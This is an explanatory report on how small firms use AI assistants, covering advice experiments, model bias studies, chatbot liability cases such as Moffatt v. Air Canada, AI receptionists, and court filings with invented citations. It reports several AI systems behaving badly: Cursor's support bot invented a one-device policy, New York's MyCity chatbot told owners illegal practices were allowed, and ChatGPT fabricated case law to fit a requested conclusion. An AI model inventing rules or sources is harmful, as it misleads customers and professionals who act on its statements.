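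The explanation for this effect is less certain than the effect itself. The researchers planned to explain any differences using survey questions about management practices, time management and similar topics, but the answers showed no consistent pattern. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. In later versions, based on the same experiment, they report that weaker and stronger owners asked the assistant similar questions, and they attribute the difference to which advice the owners chose.

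In the later versions, the researchers attribute the stronger owners' success to better judgement. That is plausible, but they sorted owners by revenue and profit and didn't measure judgement. An owner can be below the median because of a bad location or a lack of cash, and a failed discount does more damage to a business with no savings.

The comparison group also included AI users. According to the online appendix, 38% of the owners who received the guides already used ChatGPT at least once a week. (*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' later account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, says that 80% had never used any such tool, which is inconsistent with the appendix.) If many owners with the guides were getting advice from ChatGPT, the experiment probably understates the effects of AI advice, both good and bad.

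### Why nobody catches bad advice

The milk seller, like the executives who forecast Nvidia's share price, had no document to check the advice against. He could find out whether yoghurt would sell only by trying it. Sales also depend on the season, the weather and competitors, so even after trying the advice, an owner may never learn whether it was bad. An owner whose discount fails is likely to blame slow trade and may ask the assistant for another suggestion.

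In a larger firm, a finance manager might question a price cut before it took effect, but the owner of a one-person shop has to review the advice she asked for herself. She is in the same position as the contractor in the Kenyan and Nigerian interviews who used AI for a proposal in an unfamiliar field.

Having to justify a decision to somebody else may help. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, describes a theoretical model in which managers who use AI as a shortcut when short of time may gradually lose the judgement that comes from experience, while those who must explain and defend their decisions may improve theirs. The researchers haven't shown that this happens in real firms. Still, an owner could easily explain a planned price cut to her accountant, who would probably ask how much more she needs to sell.

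In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Otis and colleagues suggest decision checklists, warnings about tactics that destroy margins, and a human adviser for high-stakes decisions. They also suggest giving the assistant the firm's accounts so that it can filter out advice that doesn't fit the firm. The Kenyan experiment tested none of these measures. It included a general warning that the advice might be wrong, but the weaker owners still lost money.

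A small trial is the closest an owner can get to checking this kind of advice. The fast-food owner tried one special meal before thinking about a new menu. A shop could discount a single product for two weeks and compare its profit with that of similar products at full price. The result would be rough, but the shop would lose little if the idea was bad.

### Fashionable advice from newer models

A 2026 study of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, suggests that generic advice remains a problem in models newer than GPT-4. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, who described the study in the *Harvard Business Review*, call the problem "trendslop", meaning advice that follows management fashions more closely than the facts of the case.

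*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes 15,000 simulations in which researchers asked models to choose between two strategies for a firm, such as long-term or short-term growth, or using technology to replace workers or to assist them. Advice based on each firm's details should have varied from firm to firm, but the models usually favoured the same side, and often still did when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies.

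The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* reports that detailed company descriptions reduced the bias in the study only modestly. This is discouraging for managers who hope to get tailored advice by writing a longer prompt, although the assistant still can't take account of facts they leave out.

Helping workers with technology may be the better choice for most firms, so a model that always recommends it isn't necessarily wrong. A good human consultant might recommend it most of the time too. The simulations don't show what would have happened to a firm that followed the advice. The Kenyan experiment measured that, but it used an older model and didn't test whether the model's suggestions varied enough from firm to firm.

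Models can also favour existing plans over new ones. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports on a study of 11 models that covered vehicle purchases, recipes, home heating and climate policy. When researchers asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models agreed 70% of the time if the plan was already in place, but only 34% if it was new. The study didn't cover business decisions, but an owner could test an assistant the same way by asking whether to keep Sunday opening and, in a separate chat, whether to introduce it. If the assistant recommends keeping it but advises against starting it, the wording may have influenced the answer more than the facts did, unless there are real costs to switching.

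### Narrow tasks and open problems

In several earlier experiments, the weakest workers gained the most from AI. Otis and colleagues contrast their result with *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support staff who received suggested replies from an assistant. That assistant narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers by helping the least skilled staff most, whereas the assistant in Kenya widened it.

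Otis and colleagues think the kind of task explains the difference. A support worker answers one customer's question at a time and can often use the suggested reply with little change, so a beginner can send an answer that an experienced colleague would already have known. A business owner has to decide which problem to tackle, which suggestion fits and how to carry it out.

A simple formula shows why the choice of advice matters. If an owner acts on a good suggestion with probability p and on a bad one otherwise, then

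expected effect = p × gain from good advice − (1 − p) × loss from bad advice

Suppose good advice raises profits by 10% and bad advice lowers them by 10%. An owner who chooses well 80% of the time gains 6% on average, and one who chooses at random gains nothing. An owner so drawn to generic ideas that she chooses well only 30% of the time loses 4%. On a narrow task where nearly every suggestion is good, all three owners would gain.

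*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a trial with 305 MBA students, found that help from a language model increased the number of strategic alternatives they came up with. A longer list doesn't help someone who can't tell which ideas are good, and ten more products to consider would have given the milk seller more chances to pick a wrong one.

The distinction between narrow and open tasks is plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways. The support staff were employees doing work their company had defined, while the Kenyan owners could use the assistant for anything or ignore it. The experiments also measured success differently, one by the quality of replies to customers and the other by firms' profits.

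Findings on programmers are also mixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a large field experiment at three firms in which less experienced developers gained more from AI tools. But in their magazine account, Otis and colleagues cite evidence that the most experienced developers benefit most.

Most small firms have both kinds of task. A letting agency may benefit when a new receptionist uses suggested replies to routine questions about viewings, but it may lose money when its owner asks the same assistant how to win more landlords.

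### Startups that saw how others use AI

The Kenyan owners received a tool and had to work out for themselves what to use it for. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment that addressed this problem. The researchers studied 515 high-growth startups and showed some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI.

Those startups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for workers didn't change.

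Average revenue nearly doubled, but the typical startup probably gained less, because the largest gains went to firms in the top tenth. If ten startups each earn $10,000 and one grows to $100,000 while the other nine stay the same, average revenue rises to 1.9 times its original level. The real results weren't that extreme, but a dentist or florist who reads "1.9 times" should remember how uneven startup revenue is.

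High-growth startups are also poor stand-ins for most small firms. They are looking for new products and ways of working, and many have technical staff who can build and test their ideas. An established florist already knows what she sells and can't multiply her sales just by finding more uses for software. The reported results don't include how many AI errors reached customers, so faster growth could have come with more mistakes.

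The experiment still suggests that examples from other firms can help people find worthwhile uses for AI. It doesn't show that examples would have protected the weaker Kenyan owners, who had plenty of ideas but chose ones that didn't work for them.

### A British trial still under way

A trial in the United Kingdom covers firms that are more like ordinary small firms. Aristidou (2025), in *AI Adoption*, registered a plan to invite 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms to half-day workshops in December 2025 and then randomly assign them to three groups. About 200 firms would get nothing more, about 50 would get a paid AI tool free for a year, and about 50 would get the tool plus nine months of free consulting. The support runs until 31 December 2026, so final results aren't available yet.

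Every firm in the trial attends a workshop, so the trial can show whether a tool or a consultant adds anything to the workshop, but not whether the workshop itself helps. The researchers plan to measure firms' AI use, revenue, new products and number of employees, partly from official company records. The registered outcomes don't include errors or the time that staff spend checking.

The two smaller groups may also be too small to detect realistic effects. With 50 firms in one group and 200 in the other, the standard error of the difference is √(1/50 + 1/200), or about 0.16 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.44 standard deviations. Adjusting for each firm's earlier revenue would make the comparison more precise, but a loss as small as the weaker Kenyan owners' 0.09 standard deviations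 would probably still go unnoticed among the British firms.

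## Case reports of assistants that answer customers

When a chatbot or an AI receptionist deals with customers directly, only the customer can catch a mistake in time, and customers usually know the firm's rules less well than its staff do. Much of the evidence on these mistakes comes from individual cases that reached a tribunal, a watchdog or a journalist.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-documented case concerns a cheaper fare for bereaved passengers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) sets out the facts and explains his decision as a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. All sums are in Canadian dollars.

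Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced bereavement fare by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it would not consider requests after travel.

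Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it afterwards. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the outbound flight and $845.38 for the return, and applied for the refund on 17 November. The two sides exchanged emails until February 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An employee then admitted, 89 days after the chat, that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Checking the chatbot's answers to a few common questions against the policy pages would probably have revealed the contradiction sooner.

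To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This means that the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it had been careless in making the statement, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result. Rivers found that the duty followed from the relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada fought the claim on three main grounds:

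- It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.
- It argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on another page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.
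- It relied on the terms of its tariff but didn't supply them, so Rivers rejected the defence for lack of evidence. The decision therefore leaves open whether a suitable contract term could protect a firm.

Rivers also accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare. He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, or $812.02 in total.

The damages calculation contains two $10 errors, both of which reduced Moffatt's award. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare with taxes and charges comes to $464.23, not $474.23. The damages should have been $670.88, not $650.88. Lawyers who wrote about the case two years later still gave the lower figure, so careful readers of a short document can miss an addition error when they have no reason to redo the sum.

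An employee may have written the wrong refund rule into a script for Air Canada's chatbot. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People still often cite the case as an example of fabrication. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for instance, describes the rule as a chatbot's invention. The tribunal's reasoning would be the same either way, because Rivers held the airline responsible for its website, whatever software it used.

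### Whether other courts agree

A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, written for Canadian lawyers, says the rules on AI and company liability probably won't come from a small claims court. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African courts might accept the tribunal's reasoning, but report that no South African case has tested it yet.

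A German court reached a similar result in a case about AI-generated search summaries. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable on 9 June 2026 for its AI Overviews, which appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did so. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

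A US state court in Georgia gave warnings more weight in May 2025, when it dismissed a radio host's claim in Walters v. OpenAI that ChatGPT had defamed him by producing a false accusation of embezzlement. ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and the journalist who had asked the question soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. Moffatt, by contrast, believed the chatbot and spent money because of it. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot about its returns policy is much closer to Moffatt's position than to the journalist's.

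Heaton, who writes for a technology consultancy, concludes from the Munich ruling that any business is responsible for what its AI tells customers. The ruling alone doesn't establish this, because Google had built the system itself, while a florist, for example, might only subscribe to a chatbot. *Moffatt* supports his conclusion better, since Rivers didn't ask who had built the chatbot.

Legislators in New York State have considered a bill, S7263, on who is liable when a chatbot gives advice that normally requires a professional licence. PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate floor* explains that the bill would make the business that deploys the chatbot responsible, whatever its size, but not developers who only license the technology to it. A small accountancy firm could then be liable for its chatbot's legal advice while the chatbot's supplier was not. Customers could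 sue, and according to PYMNTS, the business would still be liable if it had told them they were talking to an AI. Such a notice may not protect customers much either, since general warnings had a weak effect in experiments.

### Rules that did not exist and advice that was illegal

In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, invented a company policy. The editor had been logging users out when they switched between computers. When one user emailed to ask why, the bot, which signed itself "Sam", replied that a subscription covered only one device. The user posted the reply on Reddit, and other customers said they were cancelling. About three hours later, an employee wrote on Reddit that the bot had been wrong. Cursor apologised and began labelling its AI replies to support emails.

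The bot should have passed the question to a person because it had no written rule to quote. Cursor corrected the error quickly because its staff could see customers discussing the product in public. A dental practice's patients have no such forum, and a patient who receives an invented cancellation rule may simply obey it.

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with local rules. About five months later, in March 2024, the news organisation The Markup tested it and reported that, according to its answers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The city left the chatbot running with a stronger warning.

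The city could have found these errors the way The Markup did, by asking questions its own lawyers could answer. Nobody knows how many business owners followed the advice, and they were unlikely to report the errors. A café owner who takes a share of the tips because a city website says she may, for example, has no reason to complain, and she may learn that the answer was wrong only when an employee takes action against her.

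### A receptionist that could not understand a caller

An assistant can also fail customers without giving a wrong answer. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman recovering from a stroke who couldn't make her doctor's AI receptionist, Emma, understand her. The stroke had fragmented her speech and left her with the use of only one hand. She relied on speakerphone, but the system told her to turn it off. Corbeels (2026), in *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, adds that she was 71 and tried five times to book an appointment. She moved to another practice, and the South Yorkshire surgery has since withdrawn the system. Neither account reports how long it had been in use.

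Healthwatch Rotherham, a local patients' watchdog, found that Emma responded poorly to regional accents and speech impediments. Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, says that it has trained the system on many accents and dialects, that callers can always choose to speak to staff, and that over 90% of patients have noticed an improvement. If that figure covers only people who got through, it excludes those who hung up.

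Healthwatch Doncaster, a neighbouring watchdog, investigated the wider use of such systems. Its report, *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), explains that the AI receptionist answers every call at once, asks why the patient is ringing, and sends the surgery a written request. Staff read each request and decide what to do, and a doctor makes any clinical decision. But staff can review only the requests that reach them. One patient, in serious pain, couldn't make the system understand her. It told her to go to A&E, the hospital emergency department, and she hung up in tears, but the surgery would have counted her call as answered.

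A surgery can report that every call was answered even when some callers gave up. If it receives 400 calls a day and one caller in twenty gives up, 20 people a day go without help. Almost no surgeries count these callers, although Healthwatch Doncaster asks them to.

The most common complaint was that the system couldn't understand Yorkshire accents. One patient couldn't get her answers across in four calls. When the system failed to recognise a word, it could ask the caller to spell it, sometimes as "M for Mike". Spelling is a sensible safeguard, because a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong prescription. But the extra work falls mostly on people with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English, and many patients can't spell the names of their medicines.

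At one surgery, callers who couldn't manage the phone system began queuing outside before 8 a.m. and took the same-day appointments. People still answering questions on the phone found none left and accused those in the queue outside of pushing in. Patients took out their anger on the receptionists, and the surgery stopped same-day bookings in person, the only method that had worked for people who couldn't use the phone system. The surgery has since switched the system off.

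### Why the same product worked at some surgeries

Other surgeries have kept the system. A practice manager in Barnsley told Healthwatch Doncaster that staff morale had collapsed at first and that she had wanted to stop, but after six months she said she would do it again. Many younger patients preferred the system to waiting in a queue.

Much of what patients disliked turned out to be a setting that the surgery could change:

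- The surgery decides how many times a caller must ask for a person before the system transfers the call.
- It can choose words that transfer a caller immediately, such as "reception" or "follow-up".
- It can arrange for people without a smartphone or internet access to reach a person automatically. Most surgeries had never checked what happened to them.
- It can keep a list of phone numbers that always go straight to a person. Hardly any patients knew about this list, and at some surgeries they could ask to join it only by email or an online form.

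These settings are permission limits and escalation rules under other names. Whoever installs the system chooses them, knowingly or not, and a manager with no software staff may not realise there is a choice to make.

Healthwatch's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP*, a summary of the Doncaster report, concludes that results depended heavily on how well surgeries set up and supported the system. Where it went well, somebody read the output, reported mistakes to the supplier and checked the corrections. Healthwatch Doncaster considers this a full-time job. One manager said that the system itself cost as much as a full-time employee, so running it well may cost about two salaries. Unlike two receptionists, the system can answer every caller at once, but it probably won't save a surgery money.

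The Gordon House surgery in London prepared well for Emma, an AI phone assistant, but the deployment still failed. Cellan-Jones reports in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* that the practice talked to other surgeries that had succeeded with Emma, set up a trial phone number and trained its staff. The practice received 350 to 400 calls a day and had lost five of its last six new receptionists. Emma ended the eight o'clock rush at first. But it recorded a patient called Peter as "Pizza", and when someone asked for medication, it didn't ask which one, so staff had to ring back. Patients discovered how to force a transfer to a person, and the queues returned. The practice gave the supplier two months' notice.

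Gordon House may have lacked someone to correct the system every day, or its patients may have been less willing to talk to a machine. Evidence from a few surgeries isn't enough to tell which. Managers may also put more effort into a system that is already working well, which would make effort look more important than it is.

The practice remains responsible for safety. NHS North East London (2026) tells each practice to carry out its own clinical safety checks before using an AI receptionist. A realistic trial at a small surgery would include calls from people with local accents, people with impaired speech and people with no internet connection. Staff who speak clearly and know what the system expects would make poor test callers.

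### Failures without a total

Almost a million patients belong to practices where Emma answers calls, according to NDTV's *Meet Emma, the AI receptionist*. If the system served 1% of them badly, about 10,000 people would be affected, more than enough to account for every complaint in the press. Reporters would probably find equally upsetting stories if the rate were 0.1% or 10%. Case reports omit the number of calls that went well, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate or to tell whether human receptionists would have failed fewer people.

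Case reports also give a distorted picture of which firms have problems. A newspaper will report on an airline's or a mayor's chatbot, but is unlikely to report on a letting agency's chatbot that gives one tenant the wrong notice period. The cases are still useful because they can show how an error got past a firm, which an error rate can't.

### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished in under two minutes, down from eleven.

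Those figures imply about 3,300 conversations a month for each of the 700 agents, or about 150 per working day. Either the agents would have handled several chats at once, or many of the questions were very simple. None of the figures measures how many answers were correct. The fall in repeat enquiries is the best evidence of quality, because a wrong answer often brings a customer back, but it misses customers who give up or never discover that the answer was wrong.

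In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said it had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that customers should always be able to speak to a person. Critics took this as an admission that replacing staff with AI had failed. Klarna said the assistant still handled about two thirds of enquiries, and later that year it raised its estimate of how many agents' work the assistant did from 700 to 853.

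Both accounts can be true, because an assistant may answer most routine questions well enough while the company has too few people left to handle disputed payments and suspected fraud. If most questions were routine, the average satisfaction score would hardly show this problem. A small firm that copies Klarna has less room for this mistake, because it may have only one employee who can deal with the difficult cases.

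### Laws on reaching a person

A new California law requires large companies to give customers access to a person. The law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It covers businesses that serve customers living in California and have more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. These businesses may not present a chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled.

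A customer must be able to ask for a person through a simple menu choice, command or spoken request during business hours. The company must then make a good-faith effort to either connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once connected, the customer should not wait more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total.

The law's 15-minute rule doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law exempts hospitals when they communicate about care, appointments or billing, as well as consumer credit agencies and some regulated telephone and water services. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company meets the good-faith test if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to comply with the law, so one missed call-back isn't necessarily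 a violation.

Labour unions supported the bill, and banking and technology associations opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026). The first version allowed only five minutes, and GovTech reports that lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) argued that the five-minute version was too rigid. The appointment option addresses part of that objection, since a company can spread the calls over the next day instead of staffing for the busiest quarter of an hour.

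Under the law, a customer service agent can be any employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service, whether or not they have the authority to settle the problem. An airline could therefore connect someone like Moffatt to a person within 15 minutes and still leave the refund unresolved for months.

Ordinary shops, surgeries and letting agencies fall far below the $500 million threshold, but small firms may still benefit through the software they buy. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, which sell customer-service software, are building the handover to a person into their AI products. Zendesk has also stopped charging for conversations that a person finishes, which removes one reason for firms that pay it per conversation to keep customers with the bot.

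A separate New York State bill, S08874, would apply to much smaller firms. According to LegiPlex, it covers any individual or entity that uses AI to influence customer interactions, including through automated support. The firm would have to explain the AI's role in plain English when a customer first encountered it and, where necessary, say how to get help from a person. The South Yorkshire surgeries show why the wording of those instructions matters, because a list of callers who can bypass the machine is of little use to a patient who has to fill in an online form to join it.

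## Case reports of documents sent out unchecked

When an assistant only drafts a document, somebody in the firm can check it before it goes out, but sometimes that person signs it without checking. Court filings are the best record of this, because opponents and judges look up the cases a filing cites, and judges publish what they find. Many of these unchecked filings come from lawyers who work alone or with a few colleagues.

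The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited six court opinions ChatGPT had made up, and then stood by them. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, the judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions.

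### How many cases, and from which firms

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court cases involving AI-invented material since spring 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it omits false citations that no judge noticed.

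The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. However, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. Court decisions can also come many months after the filing, so the 2026 figures partly reflect documents filed in 2025.

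Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public bodies responsible, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. These figures don't show that small firms are more careless, because small practices dominate the American legal profession and Pfefferkorn had no count of how many filings firms of each size make.

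The tool is known in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT was used in 18 of those, but some lawyers had used products made for legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such products gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those products have changed since the study. A lawyer who paid for one had more reason to trust it than a user of a free chatbot did.

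### One brief and five signatures

*Memorandum and Order* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Kansas, shows how false citations got past five lawyers. Lexos Media had sued the retailer Overstock over patents on changing the cursor image on a website. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert because he had worked from an incomplete definition of "cursor image". Lexos's reply was due on 7 July 2025.

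A Texas lawyer with over thirty years' experience wrote the document. He worked with one paralegal, and his mother and aunt were dying. By his own account, he had never used ChatGPT before. He wrote a first draft, asked ChatGPT for cases to support it, and sent the result to his colleagues. For the second draft, he asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request, with supporting case law. His prompt specified the conclusion in advance, and ChatGPT produced authorities that closely fitted it.

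| Lawyer | What he did with the reply | What he relied on | Penalty besides a public reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Wrote it and didn't check ChatGPT's cases | He may have thought he had already checked them | $5,000, removal from the case, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead lawyer | Never looked at it | The drafter, and his own firm's ban on AI | $3,000 and an order to introduce checking procedures at his firm |
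| Senior lawyer at the lead lawyer's firm | Never looked at it, and was abroad on holiday when it went in | The drafter, and the firm's ban on AI | $3,000 |
| Junior lawyer at the same firm | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | The drafter's experience; nobody had asked him to check the law | None |
| Local lawyer in Kansas | Read it on the day it was due and filed it, but looked nothing up | The drafter and the junior lawyer | $1,000 |

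Overstock's lawyers looked up the citations in Lexos's filing and sent the court a table of the false and misleading ones. Eight days later, Lexos asked for permission to file a corrected version. Judge Julie Robinson noticed the problem only when she read the papers several months later. She refused to let Lexos substitute new authorities, which left its argument with three case citations. In February 2026 she fined four of the lawyers a total of $12,000.

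The local lawyer had filed the document but paid the smallest fine. He accepted that checking it had been his duty, while the two who had never opened it accepted no responsibility. He also voluntarily stopped sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for a year.

Other courts have punished lawyers more heavily for how they responded. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The company puts the median penalty at $3,000, including awards of legal fees, across the American cases involving lawyers where the database lists a sum. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four invented cases and had broken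 other rules.

### How review becomes a formality

Each of the five lawyers left checking the citations to somebody else or thought it was already done. Their decisions weren't independent. If they had been, and each lawyer had had an even chance of checking, the chance that nobody would check would have been 0.5^5, or about 3%. But the local lawyer skipped the check because two others had worked on the draft, and one of those two was a junior who deferred to the drafter. Adding another reviewer can therefore make each person less likely to check. The law firm MBHB warns in *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* that even large firms have filed invented cases because they hadn't made one person responsible for checking citations.

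A signature doesn't show how carefully the signer checked the citations, or whether they opened the document at all. In American federal courts, it certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, but it doesn't record what they looked up. A firm could require the reviewer to save the page that supports each citation and file it with the draft. Saving a page that is already open takes a few seconds, and a colleague can quickly see which pages are missing.

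*Commit or Abstain?* describes proposals in California and Texas to make lawyers, or whoever signs a filing, explicitly take responsibility for whether its citations are real. That would make fake citations harder to excuse, but the Kansas lawyers had already vouched for their legal arguments by signing, and a more explicit statement won't help if people sign without reading.

The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI for writing court documents. Its lawyers treated the ban as a reason not to suspect the draft, although it didn't apply to the drafter, who worked elsewhere. The drafter promised never to use AI to find cases, but Robinson also considered this insufficient, because the drafter's main fault was failing to check what the AI produced.

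Invented citations are also hard to spot by reading. The Kansas filing cited *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, a case that doesn't exist, with a docket number, a date, a page number and the initials of a real Kansas judge. The docket number belonged to a social security appeal that Robinson herself had handled. The local lawyer had noticed an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, found the original case and corrected it. The citations in this filing were complete, so nothing prompted him to check them.

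Courts differ on whether receiving a draft late excuses a lawyer for not checking it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each but not their local colleague, who had received the brief at the last minute. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another case, in which a court ordered a local lawyer to pay more than $14,000 for failing to participate meaningfully. An office manager who receives a tender an hour before the deadline has the same problem, and may need to ask for more time or refuse to sign.

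### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Large firms with specialist staff make the same mistake. In 2025 Deloitte Australia produced an A$439,000 report for a government department on an automated system that penalises welfare recipients. *Why do AI models hallucinate*, by dustincoledata, says the report misspelled a federal judge's name, quoted words she never wrote and cited academic papers that didn't exist.

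Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the department published the report. The report credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. A reader who didn't know her work would have had no reason to question the title.

Deloitte admitted that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It didn't say that AI had caused the errors, but it disclosed in the corrected version that the team had used GPT-4o. Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations. Rudge objected that the corrections replaced single false references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims hadn't come from any particular source.

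His objection applies to any document with an invented source. Even after the reference is replaced, somebody still has to check whether the claim is true. Vaquill AI describes an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. The court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a cover-up.

Other consultancies had similar problems in 2026. EY withdrew a report after 16 of its 27 citations proved to be invented, misattributed or broken, and KPMG withdrew one after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of 45, according to dustincoledata.

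### Paying someone to repair a website

Errors in everyday marketing and web work usually attract less attention. Search Engine Journal's *Relying Too Much On AI Is Backfiring For Businesses* recounts a case from a BBC report in which a hospitality company used AI to write its website text, then hired the freelance writer Sarah Skidd to revise it. She found the text too bland to interest customers and spent 20 hours rewriting it.

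In the other case, a client of Create Designs, a British digital agency, used AI-generated code to update an event page. The code crashed the whole website, which was down for three days and cost $485 to repair. If the site normally earned $200 a day, it would have lost $600 in sales, more than the cost of the repair.

Sophie Warner, the agency's co-owner, said that some clients are reluctant to admit they used AI, which makes faults slower and more expensive to diagnose. Skidd and Warner earn money from repairs and don't see the AI-written pages that work well.

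### What the missing checks would have taken

The times in this table are rough estimates for someone who knows where to look.

| Error | Check that would have caught it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Court case that doesn't exist | Look up the citation in a legal database | 1 minute each |
| False quotation from a real case or judge | Open the decision and search for a few of the quoted words | 3 minutes each |
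| Real case that doesn't support the point | Read the cited passage and the pages around it | 15 minutes each |
| Invented book or paper | Search for the title and check the author's list of publications | 2 minutes each |
| Bland website text | Mark every sentence that would suit a competitor equally well | 10 minutes a page |
| Code that crashes a website | Back up the site and try the change on a copy | 30 minutes |

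The Kansas reply misused eleven cases. Looking up all eleven would have taken 11 minutes and exposed two of them, the invented *Hockett* and a real case with the wrong court and year. Searching the other nine for the quoted words would have taken 27 minutes and exposed seven more. The reply didn't quote the last two, so somebody would have had to spend half an hour reading them. The whole check would have taken about 70 minutes, which is little compared with $12,000 in fines.

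A thorough check of any one of the eleven would have been enough to show that something was wrong. Spot checks can work even when most citations are real. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York case in which a lawyer played down the problem by saying that only 14 of 60 cited cases were invented. Looking up five of the 60 at random would have given a 75% chance of finding at least one invented case, and looking up ten would have given a 95% chance. The lawyer kept filing false citations after the court had demanded an explanation, and the judge entered judgment against the client.

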